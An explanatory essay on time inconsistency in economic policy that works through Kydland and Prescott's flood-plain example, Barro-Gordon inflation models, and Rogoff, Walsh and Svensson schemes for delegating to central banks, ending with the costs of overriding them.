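# Time inconsistency and delegation to independent enforcers

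## What is time inconsistency, and why would anyone want to be bound?

Time inconsistency occurs when the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The problem is worst for those with power. A government can gain by promising restraint now and gain again by breaking the promise later. Other people foresee this and do not believe the promise, so the government never gains from making it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the problem its standard form, and the two economists received the Nobel prize in economics in 2004, partly for that work. One common remedy is to hand the decision, or the punishment of a breach, to a separate body such as a central bank or a court.

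Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off with no houses there, but once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will build no levees. If people believed this, nobody would move in and there would be no houses to protect. But a sensible buyer expects the government to want to build the levees once he and his neighbours live there. So people build the houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, retell the story with disaster relief in place of levees. The waste is plainer in their version because the river destroys the houses, taxpayers compensate the owners in full, and the cycle starts again.

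As Kydland and Prescott recognise, a law against building on the flood plain would prevent all this by taking the choice away from the buyers. Many other promises cannot be secured this way, because a government cannot order workers to expect stable prices or lenders to feel safe.

### Why the consistent policy is the worse one

In Kydland and Prescott's definition, a policy is consistent if in every period the government does what is best at that point, taking past decisions as given and assuming that it will choose in the same way later. A consistent policy need not be the best one. On the flood plain, the consistent policy is to build the levees. "No levees" is a better plan, but it is inconsistent because the government will abandon it. Some later writers use the word in the opposite sense. Buol and Vaughan, for example, call the outcome with no houses and no relief "time-consistent".

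Two periods are enough to show why the consistent policy does worse. In the first, people decide whether to build. In the second, the government decides about levees. When the second period arrives, the government weighs what the levees cost against the good they do, including their effect on what people do from then on, and it stops where a little more levee would add as much cost as benefit. A planner who could fix the levees in advance would weigh one thing more. People build in the first period according to what they expect in the second, so the levee decision also changes the number of houses. The condition for the best plan is therefore the government's second-period condition plus an extra term:

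(effect of the later policy on earlier decisions) × (effect of those earlier decisions on welfare)

In the second period the government leaves this term out, which is correct at that point because the houses are already built and no decision about levees can change that. The two conditions agree only if the term is zero, which would require either that people ignore future policy when they make their decisions or that their decisions have no effect on welfare.

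This problem arises even when the government is far-sighted and well informed. Milton Friedman had already argued for fixed rules in economic policy because, in his view, governments know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that knows everything it needs to, shares everyone's objective and cares about the entire future, and it still ends up building the levees. It lacks a "mechanism to induce future policymakers to take into consideration" how expectations about their choices affect what people do today. Economists say such a government acts under discretion, which means that it chooses whatever is best at each moment and makes no binding promise about the future. The alternative is commitment, an arrangement that removes a future choice or attaches a penalty to it. Credibility is the degree to which others believe that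 the government will keep its promise.

The same problem arises wherever people must put something at stake before the government acts. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, yet few people would run patent policy that way, because they can see that it would discourage the next invention. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) works through a starker case, taxes on capital. People decide this year how much to save, and the government sets tax rates next year. A government that could fix the rates in advance would spread the burden between capital and wages, because a heavy tax on capital discourages saving. But once the savings exist, a tax can no longer shrink them, so the government does best to take all the income from capital before it taxes wages. Savers foresee a rate of 100 per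 cent and save nothing. The government must then raise all its revenue from wages, at a higher rate than otherwise needed, and everyone is worse off than if it had been able to fix the rates in advance.

It is odd that a benevolent government and identical citizens should end up in this trap. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, names two conditions that produce it. Expectations about future policy must shape what people do now, and each person's actions must affect others in ways he does not take into account. She adds that the citizens' interests are less aligned than they seem, because the citizens are alike but do not act as a team. Each family on the flood plain gets a protected house while everybody pays for the levee.

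### Ulysses, and how a government differs from him

Two decades earlier, Strotz (1955) had described a person who cannot rely on himself even when nobody else is involved. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, this person draws up the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth over his life and is free to reconsider it later. In general, he will not stick to the plan, even if his desires and means turn out exactly as he expected.

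The reason is how he discounts the future. If the weight he gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, the weights change as time passes. Suppose he gives this year's pleasures a weight of 1, next year's 0.5 and those of the year after 0.4. In 1956 he values 1957 and 1958 almost equally, at 0.5 and 0.4, and plans to spread his spending over both. When 1957 comes, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and he spends more that year than he had planned. Only a constant discount rate avoids this. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each year always counts for twice as much as the next, so he keeps to his plan.

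According to Strotz, people who know they will later abandon their plans can settle for the best plan they will actually follow, or they can precommit by removing later options or attaching penalties to them. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest, and he also explained Christmas savings clubs with poor returns as precommitment. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, because people who do not know their future tastes and opportunities will give something up to keep their options open.

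Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, and the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) opens *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* with the same episode. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him up, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, adds a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold down Captain Ahab, who is pleading with them, while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Schelling asks what the people doing the restraining should do. If someone asks us to promise that we will frustrate him later, and then releases us from the promise when the time comes, must we still keep it, and may we? He thinks that in familiar cases we side with the earlier self, who was sober when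 he asked for help and to whom we will have to explain ourselves tomorrow. But he distrusts how easily he reaches this answer, because he writes only when he is awake, and nobody in the discussion speaks for the self who would like to stay in bed.

That doubt does not apply to the flood plain. In Strotz's work the inconsistency comes from changing preferences, while in Kydland and Prescott's, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it comes from the constraints. Ulysses at the mast wants something he did not want that morning, so whoever holds the rope sides with one Ulysses against another. Strotz concluded that a person over time is in effect an endless series of persons, so respecting the individual's own choice does not tell us which of them to obey. The government that builds the levees judges houses and levees by the same standard throughout, and its freedom to choose leaves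 it worse off by that standard, so the case for binding it does not depend on favoring its earlier preferences over its later ones.

A commitment meant to change what others expect also has to be visible to them, unlike Ulysses's ropes, which would hold him even if nobody else knew of them. If a government secretly bound itself never to build levees, people would still build houses in the expectation of levees, and floods would then destroy the houses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had argued that negotiators give up flexibility needlessly when they make a commitment the other side cannot see and understand.

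Real governments often have both problems, as well as simpler ones. Stokey notes that misguided, greedy or short-sighted people sometimes hold office, and she suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence and pressure groups rather than the pure time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott isolated. A rule that is hard to change may be worth having for those reasons alone.

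### A model of inflation

Economists have applied the idea most thoroughly to inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, in money terms, on the basis of the prices they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, labour is cheaper for firms, they hire more people, and output goes up. A government that controls inflation can therefore raise output for a while, but only by surprise. In symbols:

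y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here π (the Greek letter pi) is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Output, y, is measured relative to its natural level, the level it reaches when inflation is just what people expected and nothing else disturbs the economy. The last term, ε (epsilon), is a shock that nobody could foresee, such as a jump in the price of oil. The government wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

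Loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the further inflation is from zero. The second part is the harm from output that misses its target, k. λ (lambda) is the weight the government puts on output relative to inflation. Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare set out the problem in much this form.

The temptation exists only if k is greater than zero, which means that the government wants more output than the economy produces on its own. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) writes the model in terms of unemployment and gives a reason why even a benevolent government would want this. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be efficient, so a little extra employment does some good.

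Let λ = 1 and k = 2, and leave out the shock. Suppose first that the government promises zero inflation, people believe the promise, and the government keeps it. Inflation matches expectations, so output stays at its natural level of zero, and the loss is 0² + (0 − 2)² = 4.

Suppose instead that people believe the promise and the government breaks it. Expected inflation is zero, so output equals the inflation the government chooses, and the loss is π² + (π − 2)². This is smallest at π = 1, where the loss is 2, compared with 4 if the government keeps its promise of zero inflation.

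People who know the government's incentives will not expect zero inflation. For any level of expected inflation, the government's best choice is π = (πᵉ + 2)/2. If people expect 0, it chooses 1. If they expect 1, it chooses 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it chooses 1.75. Expectations are correct only when people expect 2, because the government then chooses 2. Nobody is surprised, so output is back at zero, and the loss is 2² + (0 − 2)² = 8.

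| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of zero, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Promise of zero, believed and broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Discretion produces twice the loss of a kept promise, with no gain in output. The inflation bias is the extra inflation that results when a government cannot commit and the public knows this. In this model it equals λk, so it is largest for governments that care most about output and set the highest targets for it, even though they get no more output than other governments.

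If a government stuck at inflation of 2 delivers 0 while people still expect 2, output falls to −2, a recession. The loss is 0² + (−2 − 2)² = 16, twice the loss from delivering the 2 they expect. Good intentions alone therefore do not get the government out, because, like binding oneself in secret, they do not change what people expect.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, find the same ranking with a slightly different loss function: cheating gives the smallest loss, then the rule, then discretion. They call the gap between cheating and the rule the temptation to renege, which is 4 − 2 = 2 in the numbers above. They also ask whether concern for reputation could make the government keep its promise without outside help. Low inflation would then be a self-enforcing arrangement, one that every party with the power to break it prefers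 to keep. In their example, a government that cheats is distrusted for one period. The loss from that distrust equals the temptation, but the government discounts it because it comes later, so it is not quite enough to sustain a promise of zero inflation. Reputation can sustain a promised rate between zero and the discretionary rate, and the more patient the government is, the closer to zero that rate can be.

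The drawback of commitment comes from the shock, ε. A government bound to zero inflation in all circumstances has to let every shock pass fully into output, whereas with λ = 1, a government with discretion would offset half of it. This is Strotz's point about uncertainty again, that a party that binds itself can't adapt when something unexpected happens.

### Who holds the rope

The primer *Time Consistency*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, says that a promise about policy will hold if a future policymaker lacks either the opportunity or the incentive to break it. Removing the opportunity, which is called foreclosure, makes the action impossible. Removing the incentive leaves the action possible but gives the policymaker a reason not to take it. Governments find foreclosure hard because a legislature that can pass a law can usually repeal it. Money and Banking gives the example of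 a ban on bank bailouts. If a crisis is severe enough to make a bailout attractive, legislators will pass a new law to permit one, much as the United States Congress legislated for a rescue in 2008. Large banks expect this and take risks accordingly.

Ulysses needed a crew to keep him tied to the mast, and a government that cannot hold itself to a promise may likewise bring in someone else. The principal is the party that hands over a decision or the power to enforce a promise. The enforcer is the separate body that receives that power, such as a central bank, a court or a trust. An override is any act by which the principal takes the power back, whether by dismissing the enforcer's members, changing the law, cutting off its funding, ignoring a ruling or using force. The override cost is what the principal loses by doing so. An enforcer's independence in law, which is what the statute grants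 it, can differ greatly from its independence in practice, which is how freely it acts.

Schelling had used the purchase of a house to show how a third party can help a bargainer and how the arrangement can fail. A buyer to whom the house is worth $20,000 wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he goes higher, and shows it to the seller. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he will refuse. But the seller can find the outsider and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The negotiation then moves to the outsider, who the buyer hopes is harder to reach or has less reason to give way. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with so many people that gathering them all to negotiate would be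 too expensive. He also imagines firms that would take on such contracts as a business and would prosper only as long as they had a reputation for never renegotiating.

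## Why hand the decision to someone else, and how much does it help?

A government that wants people to believe its promise about inflation can try binding itself to a fixed rule or relying on its own reputation before it brings in an outsider. To compare these options with delegation, we add the shock ε back to the inflation example. Suppose ε is zero on average and has a variance of 4, so it typically pushes output about 2 points up or down. The government sees the shock before it chooses inflation, but workers and firms must agree on wages before they see it. As before, λ = 1 and k = 2.

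The expected loss now has three parts. The government wants output of 2 but gets 0 on average, which adds 4 under any arrangement that does not fool the public. Average inflation adds its square. The shocks add 4 if policy does not respond to them, or 2 if policy offsets half of each one, which is the best it can do. Under discretion, the government offsets half of each shock but average inflation is 2, so the expected loss is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. If the government could commit in advance to a full plan, it would still offset half of each shock but keep average inflation at zero, for an expected loss of 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. No remedy can reduce the expected loss below 6 as long as the public understands what the government is doing.

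### A fixed rule

A rule of zero inflation in all circumstances produces a loss of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. That is better than discretion, but only because the shocks in this example are fairly small. Once the variance of the shocks passes 8, the rule does more harm than the inflation bias it removes. At a variance of 16, the loss is 20 under the rule and 16 under discretion.

The obvious improvement is a rule that depends on the shock, lowering inflation by half a point for every point that output rises unexpectedly and raising it by half a point for every point that output falls. Barro (1982), in *Inflationary Finance under Discretion and Rules*, distinguishes such fully contingent rules from simple ones, which steady expectations but give up some useful flexibility. In the example, the contingent rule reaches 6. But somebody has to measure ε. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts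 and Inflation Targets Revisited*, point out that shocks of this kind may have a clear meaning only inside an economic model, and economists use more than one. A government that inflated for the sake of jobs could claim to be responding to a shock, and nobody could prove otherwise.

### Reputation

Reputation can hold a government to its promise without an outsider or a written rule. Without the shock, breaking a believed promise of zero inflation gains the government 2, as before. If the public then distrusts it for one year, next year's loss is 8 instead of 4. The government keeps its promise if this extra loss of 4, multiplied by its discount factor (the weight it gives to next year's losses relative to this year's), is at least 2, so the discount factor must be at least 1/2.

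This is more hopeful than the result in Barro and Gordon, where one year of distrust was never quite enough to sustain zero inflation. The results differ because Barro and Gordon use a loss function in which each extra point of surprise inflation does as much good as the last, which makes cheating more attractive. They note that with other loss functions the threshold could fall on either side of 1. The model therefore does not show whether reputation is enough, because that depends on how quickly the benefits of extra surprise inflation diminish.

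The threshold of 1/2 also holds with shocks if the government makes the contingent promise and the public can check it. Whatever the shock, the government then gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 − 6 = 4 from a year of distrust. If it instead promises exactly zero inflation, it loses only 10 − 8 = 2 from a year of distrust, while a shock that cuts output by 2 raises the gain from cheating to 8, so reputation alone cannot make this rigid promise believable in this economy.

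Barro and Gordon suggest that if the public can't separate the government's choices from events outside its control, people will withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some critical level. An unlucky government will then sometimes be distrusted like a dishonest one. They also acknowledge that nothing in their model determines how long distrust lasts. The government would have no reason to keep its promise if trust came back at once, while a discount factor of 1/3 would be enough to make the government keep it in the example above if trust never came back. Millions of people who set prices and wages separately would somehow have to settle on the same period of distrust.

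A known end date weakens the promise even more. In the last year, the government has no future trust to lose, so it cheats. Everyone expects this, so there is no trust worth protecting in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise is not credible even at the start. If the relationship only might end, the government gives less weight to the future, so a government that would otherwise be patient enough to keep its promise may break it if it expects to lose the next election.

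The temptation to inflate also changes over time. Surprise inflation raises employment and reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the United States public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the $8 billion it earned that year from creating money. A war adds to the temptation because the government needs revenue and gives less weight to the future. In their account, a government that wants room to inflate in an emergency must first keep inflation lower than people expect in ordinary times, even if that causes a recession. This is hard for a government that will face voters before the emergency comes.

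### Rogoff's conservative banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who places "too large" a weight on steady inflation relative to employment. The government cannot simply decide to care less about output, because the public knows what the government wants. But it can appoint someone who does care less and let her decide without interference.

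Let w be the weight the banker gives to output, where society's own weight is 1. She chooses inflation under discretion, just as the government did, but with w in place of λ. Average inflation is then 2w, and she offsets a share w/(1 + w) of each shock. Society judges the results by its own weight, so its expected loss is

4 + 4w² + 4(1 + w²)/(1 + w)²

The first 4 comes from the unreachable output target, the second term from average inflation, and the last from the shocks. The loss is 10 when w = 1, where the banker acts as the government would, and 8 when w = 0, where she ignores output and so behaves exactly like the fixed rule. The loss is lowest, at about 6.9, when w is about 0.3. Average inflation is then 0.6, and the banker offsets a little under a quarter of each shock.

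The best weight on output always lies between zero and society's own weight, which is 1 here. Lowering the banker's weight from 1 to 0.9 cuts average inflation from 2 to 1.8, which reduces the loss by 0.76. Her response to shocks was ideal at a weight of 1, so making it slightly worse adds less than 0.01 to the loss. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 moves average inflation slightly above its ideal level, which adds only 0.04 to the loss, while the better response to shocks reduces the loss by about 0.66. Rogoff's general proof uses the same fact, that small departures from an optimum barely increase the loss, to show that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

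How conservative she should be depends on how volatile the economy is. If the variance of the shocks is 16 instead of 4, the best weight rises from about 0.3 to about 0.5, because ignoring larger shocks does more harm. In *Conservative Central Banks*, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018) applied Rogoff's model to economies with different degrees of volatility. They found that the best banker is almost twice as averse to inflation as society is, though less so in countries where output swings more.

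### A charge on inflation, or a lower target

Rogoff's banker still leaves society 0.9 short of the best possible result. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, closed the gap by changing the banker's incentives, not her preferences. She shares society's aims but also faces a penalty that rises linearly with inflation. Persson and Tabellini had already generalised the result in 1993.

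In the example the right charge is 4 for every point of inflation, measured in the same units as the loss. To see what it does, compare the choices of the different decision-makers, for any level of expected inflation and any shock:

| Decision-maker | Inflation chosen |
|---|---|
| Government with discretion | ½ × (πᵉ + 2 − ε) |
| Rogoff's banker, weight 0.3 | 0.23 × (πᵉ + 2 − ε) |
| Banker who pays Walsh's charge | ½ × (πᵉ − ε) |

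The 2 in the government's formula represents its wish for extra output, which creates the bias. The −ε represents its response to the shock, and society wants that response. Rogoff's banker multiplies the whole bracket by a smaller number, so she weakens both the bias and the response. The charge removes only the 2. The public then expects zero inflation and on average gets it, the banker offsets half of each shock, and the expected loss is 6.

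A straight-line charge can do this because it penalizes each extra point of inflation by the same amount, whether inflation is high or low. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, also from 1995, Walsh traces the bias to a policymaker who consistently understates the harm from a little more inflation because she takes expectations as given when she chooses, and the charge adds the missing amount. On average the banker pays nothing, because inflation is below zero about as often as above it, and below zero the charge becomes a reward.

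Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached the same result without a charge. The government gives the bank an inflation target equal to the rate society wants minus the inflation bias. Here the target is 0 − 2 = −2, so the bank tries to keep both (π + 2)² and its output loss small. The square expands to π² + 4π + 4, where π² is society's own dislike of inflation, 4π is Walsh's charge, and 4 is a constant that affects no decision. The bank therefore behaves like the banker who pays the charge. It aims at −2, but its wish for extra output raises inflation by 2 points, so inflation averages zero.

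| Arrangement | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Fixed rule, or a banker who ignores output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Rogoff's banker, weight 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.58 | 6.94 |
| Walsh's charge of 4 per point | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Svensson's target of −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Every total includes the 4 that comes from the unreachable output target.

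The bank in Svensson's model misses its target by 2 points on average, year after year, and everyone knows it will. Svensson concedes that such targets may lack full credibility but thinks they are much easier to introduce than a contract.

Central bankers don't pay a charge for inflation in practice, so the penalty must take another form. Persson and Tabellini mention a lost bonus, a smaller chance of reappointment and public criticism, and suspect that reputation matters far more than money to such experts. Walsh shows that dismissal can have the same effect as the charge. The government fires the banker if inflation passes a set level. The threat is believable because a replacement is available, even though the government may have welcomed the inflation.

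New Zealand came closest to writing such a contract down. As Walsh describes it, under an act that took effect in February 1990, the finance minister and the Governor of the Reserve Bank agreed on a public target of 0 to 2 per cent consumer price inflation. The agreement also listed events that could excuse a miss, including a natural disaster, a change in indirect taxes and a major loss of livestock to disease. These are all supply shocks, so the list was a rough substitute for the ε that nobody can measure. The Governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and could be dismissed for missing it. Britain has a milder arrangement, in which the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining why inflation is more than a percentage point away from its 2 per cent target.

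The charge works only on a banker who shares society's view of the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose a cautious government appoints a banker who ignores output and also imposes the charge of 4. She has no bias for the charge to correct, so she sets inflation at −2 every year, and the expected loss is 12, which is worse than under discretion. Walsh concludes that a mandate for stable prices should adjust the bank's objectives at the margin and should not become its only objective.

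Walsh also finds a problem with letting central banks set their own goals. Society gains by appointing a banker more conservative than itself, and by the same argument that banker would be better off if someone even more conservative made the decisions. If she can choose the standard she is judged by, she ends up with one that gives no weight to unemployment, however much society cares about it. This result depends on her being able to offset every disturbance to demand. Persson and Tabellini agree that the principal should set the target and arrange the evaluation, but they note that central banks do not ask for stricter accountability and that politicians may lack the expertise to design it.

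### The case for Rogoff's banker

The charge of 4 is exactly right because the bias in the example is always 2. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997), the bias varies because workers and firms learn something about the coming shock before they agree on wages.

Suppose the government and the public learn, before wages are set, that output will be 1 point lower than usual. The government now wants output 3 points above what the economy will produce on its own, so inflation under discretion is 3. The public foresees this and builds it into wages, so the extra inflation does not raise output. A charge of 4 removes 2 points of inflation and leaves 1. If they had instead learned that output would be 1 point higher than usual, inflation under discretion would have been 1, and the same charge would have pushed it down to −1. A fixed charge therefore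 gets average inflation right, but inflation still rises and falls with the news, with no benefit to output.

A charge that changed with the news would solve this, but it would have to depend on the same shocks that nobody can verify. Herrendorf and Lockwood show that a government that can't write such a contract can do better by combining a fixed charge with a conservative banker. A banker who puts less weight on output reacts less to everything, including the news. She also offsets less of the unforeseen shocks, but a small reduction there does little harm, so Rogoff's original argument applies to whatever bias the charge has missed. If the foreseen shocks in the example have a variance of 1 and the unforeseen ones a variance of 4, the best combination is a banker with a weight of about 0.5 on output and a charge of about 2.1 per point.

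Persson and Tabellini reach a similar conclusion by studying contracts. If the contract cannot depend on shocks the public already knows about, and those shocks vary enough compared with unforeseen ones, the best contract also has a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. In the inflation example, this penalty is equivalent to giving inflation more weight, which Rogoff's banker does by temperament. The penalty should be heavier the more the bias varies, and lighter the more the bank needs freedom to respond to surprises. The contract no longer achieves the result of full commitment.

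Svensson finds a related limit when unemployment is slow to recover. A recession this year then makes the government more eager to inflate next year, so the bias varies with the state of the economy. A constant charge or a constant target removes only the average bias. Even a target that moves with the economy leaves inflation too variable, unless a conservative banker of Rogoff's kind pursues it. The advantage of Walsh's and Svensson's schemes therefore applies to economies where the bias is constant and the government knows its size. When the bias varies, the schemes work best in combination.

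Discretion can also make inflation too low. When interest rates are already close to zero, a central bank can't cut them much further to fight a slump. It would like people to expect higher inflation, because that makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, but under discretion it ignores this effect when setting policy. Persson and Tabellini calculate that if rates reach zero often enough, the government should reward the bank for inflation instead of charging for it. With a moderate inflation bias of about 0.6 points and rates stuck at zero a quarter of the time, the two problems cancel out and neither a reward nor a charge is needed. *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* finds that Rogoff's banker helps here too. She dislikes inflation below the target as much as inflation above it, so she keeps it higher in normal times. Because people expect this, the economy does better when rates reach zero.

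### Agents with different aims

Rogoff's banker is an example of strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by handing a decision to an agent who wants something different. The principal gains because other people know who will decide and change their behaviour in response. Schelling had described this in bargaining three decades earlier. An insurance company that threatens to sue after a car accident is more convincing than a private citizen, because it has to carry out its threats to be believed after the next accident.

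Vickers (1985) brought the idea into the study of firms, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when every owner uses it. An owner can raise her profit by hiring a manager whose goal is not simply to maximise it. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price equal to 12 minus their combined output. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now one owner publicly promises her manager a bonus of 3 for every unit produced, on top of a share of the profit. The rival sees that the manager will want to produce more and cuts back to 3 units, because making more would lower the price too much to be worthwhile. The first firm makes 6 units at a price of 3 and earns 18, while its rival earns 9. The owner can recover the bonus by paying the manager a lower basic salary.

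The rival owner can do the same. If both choose their bonuses with the other in mind, each pays 2.4 per unit, each firm makes 4.8 units, and each earns only about 11.5. Both would be better off if neither could delegate. Delegation to a central bank is different because the people whose behaviour the government wants to change also gain from stable prices.

The right kind of agent depends on how others will react. Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward their managers for more than the full profit on an extra sale when firms compete on quantity, but for less when firms with differentiated products compete on price. The smaller reward makes managers less keen to cut prices, which lets rivals charge more too. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) shows that delegation can even lead competitors to the outcome they would have chosen together, as long as they can see each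 other's contracts and each owner is bound by their own.

A secret bonus, by contrast, lowers the firm's profit. If the rival doesn't know about it, he still makes 4 units. The eager manager makes 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and the firm earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned with no bonus. Appointing a central banker also makes things worse if the public doesn't know about it. Suppose a government appoints Rogoff's banker but the public hasn't noticed and still expects inflation of 2. In a year without shocks, she delivers inflation of about 0.9, output falls about 1.1 below its natural level, and the loss is about 10.3. The loss would have been 8 if the government had appointed nobody, and about 4.4 if the public had known about her.

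People who judge a bank by its record rather than its statute are in this position for some time after a new banker arrives. André and Dai (2025), in *How Can Inflation Contracts Discipline Central Bankers When Agents Are Learning?*, study how to design Walsh's charge for a public that forms its expectations this way. The government that appointed the banker still wants output of 2, so even people who have read the mandate will lower their expectations only if they think the government will leave it in place.

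## What stops the principal from taking the decision back?

Suppose the government hires a banker on Walsh's terms, with a charge of 4 for every point of inflation, and the public believes it will enforce them. Workers and firms expect zero inflation and agree on wages accordingly. The government would now like inflation of 1, which would cut its loss from 4 to 2, and it can get it by cancelling the charge. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if a government cannot bind itself, a government and its central bank together cannot do so either. Contracts between the two do not remove the motive to break the promise but "merely relocate it", so people who used to doubt that the government would keep inflation low now have to doubt that it will enforce the contract.

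Rogoff had raised a similar objection to his own scheme nine years earlier. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, which he presented in December 1986, he considered the view that a central bank is a "mere veil", only apparently independent because the government would overrule it as soon as it acted against the government's interests. He thought nobody could dismiss this view lightly.

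The other fallacy in McCallum's title is the belief that a central bank without a binding commitment must give in to the temptation to inflate. He thought a bank could respond to shocks while keeping average inflation at zero. But such a bank would still need a government willing not to interfere.

### If the government can change the banker's terms

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, modeled the objection by adding one step to the usual sequence. The government announces a charge on inflation, and workers and firms then set wages. In the added step, the government decides what charge it will actually apply. The banker chooses inflation last.

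If the government loses nothing by changing the charge, it cancels the charge, whatever it announced. The banker then has the same incentives as the government, the public foresees this, and inflation is 2, just as under discretion.

Jensen then gives the government a "reappointment cost", an override cost that grows with the square of the change. Rotondi (2000), in a paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out the equations. In the running example, without shocks, the cost is φ/4 × (change in the charge)², where φ measures how much the government minds changing the terms. Inflation is then 2/(1 + 4φ).

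| φ | Charge announced | Charge applied | Inflation | Government's loss, including the override cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

The government announces a charge above 4 because everyone knows it will later cut the charge a little. Delegation helps here, but no finite φ brings inflation to zero. Suppose φ is 1, the government has announced a charge of 4, and people expect zero inflation. Cutting the charge to 3.9 raises inflation by 0.025 and reduces the government's loss by about 0.1, at a cost of only 0.0025. A larger φ rules out large cuts, but halving a cut roughly halves the gain and divides the cost by four, so a small enough cut is always worth making.

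### A fixed cost of overriding

A quadratic cost suits a government that wears down a central bank gradually, perhaps by accepting a few more excuses each year. If the government instead sacks the governor or repeals the statute, most of the cost comes with the first step, so a fixed cost is more realistic.

Suppose the banker cares only about inflation and keeps it at zero, and people expect zero. Output then equals the shock ε and falls short of the government's target by 2 − ε, so the loss is (2 − ε)². If the government takes over, it closes half of the gap with surprise inflation, which halves the loss. Overriding the banker therefore gains it

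(2 − ε)²/2

The principal's gain from overriding is 2 in calm times, when ε = 0, and 8 in a deep slump, when ε = −2. If overriding has a fixed cost of 5, the principal keeps the promise in calm times but breaks it once ε falls below about −1.2.

Rotondi finds this idea of a fixed cost in the work of the political economist Susanne Lohmann. In Lohmann's 1992 model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can dismiss her at a cost. The banker knows this and gives way just enough to keep her job. In the slump above, the government would like inflation of 2. If the banker raises inflation from zero to about 0.4, the government's gain from overriding her falls from 8 to 5, which no longer exceeds the cost. The government never has to dismiss her, so a bank that has never been overridden may have avoided it by giving way under pressure.

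So far, expected inflation, πᵉ, has been zero. But if people know that inflation rises in slumps, they will expect it to be above zero on average. The gain from overriding then becomes (2 + πᵉ − ε)²/2, so the government is tempted to override more often. The table shows the results after expectations adjust, if the shocks follow a bell curve with the same variance of 4.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Expected loss |
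|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 10 |
| Override costs 5, banker never gives way | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Override costs 5, banker gives way just enough | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Zero inflation, override impossible | 0 | 8 |

If the banker never gives way, the government overrides her in about half of all years. She is no longer safe from an override even in a calm year, because expected inflation has raised the government's gain from overriding her to about 5.2. The result is worse than discretion because the government repeatedly incurs the penalty for overriding her. A banker who gives way just enough does better than a rule nobody can break, because inflation rises only in the slumps when it helps most.

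### Where the cost comes from

Rogoff suggested that slow legislatures make it hard to override the central bank. In the United States, a change to the central bank's charter must go through committee hearings and debate. This delay may be enough, because surprise inflation raises output only until people renegotiate their wages. If wages are fixed for a year and a repeal takes eighteen months, the government cannot use the repeal to exploit wages that people have already agreed. According to Rotondi, Persson and Tabellini answered McCallum similarly, arguing that changing the institution needs to be hard only while existing wage contracts last.

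But Rogoff pointed out that no legislator would use the right to stall an override if they all favoured it. He therefore thought a full explanation would have to include conflicts of interest, such as the one between creditors, who lose from surprise inflation, and debtors, who gain. Later work by Moser and by Keefer and Stasavage supports him. According to Perino's *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008), they found that delegation makes promises more credible when the bodies that can veto a change want different things.

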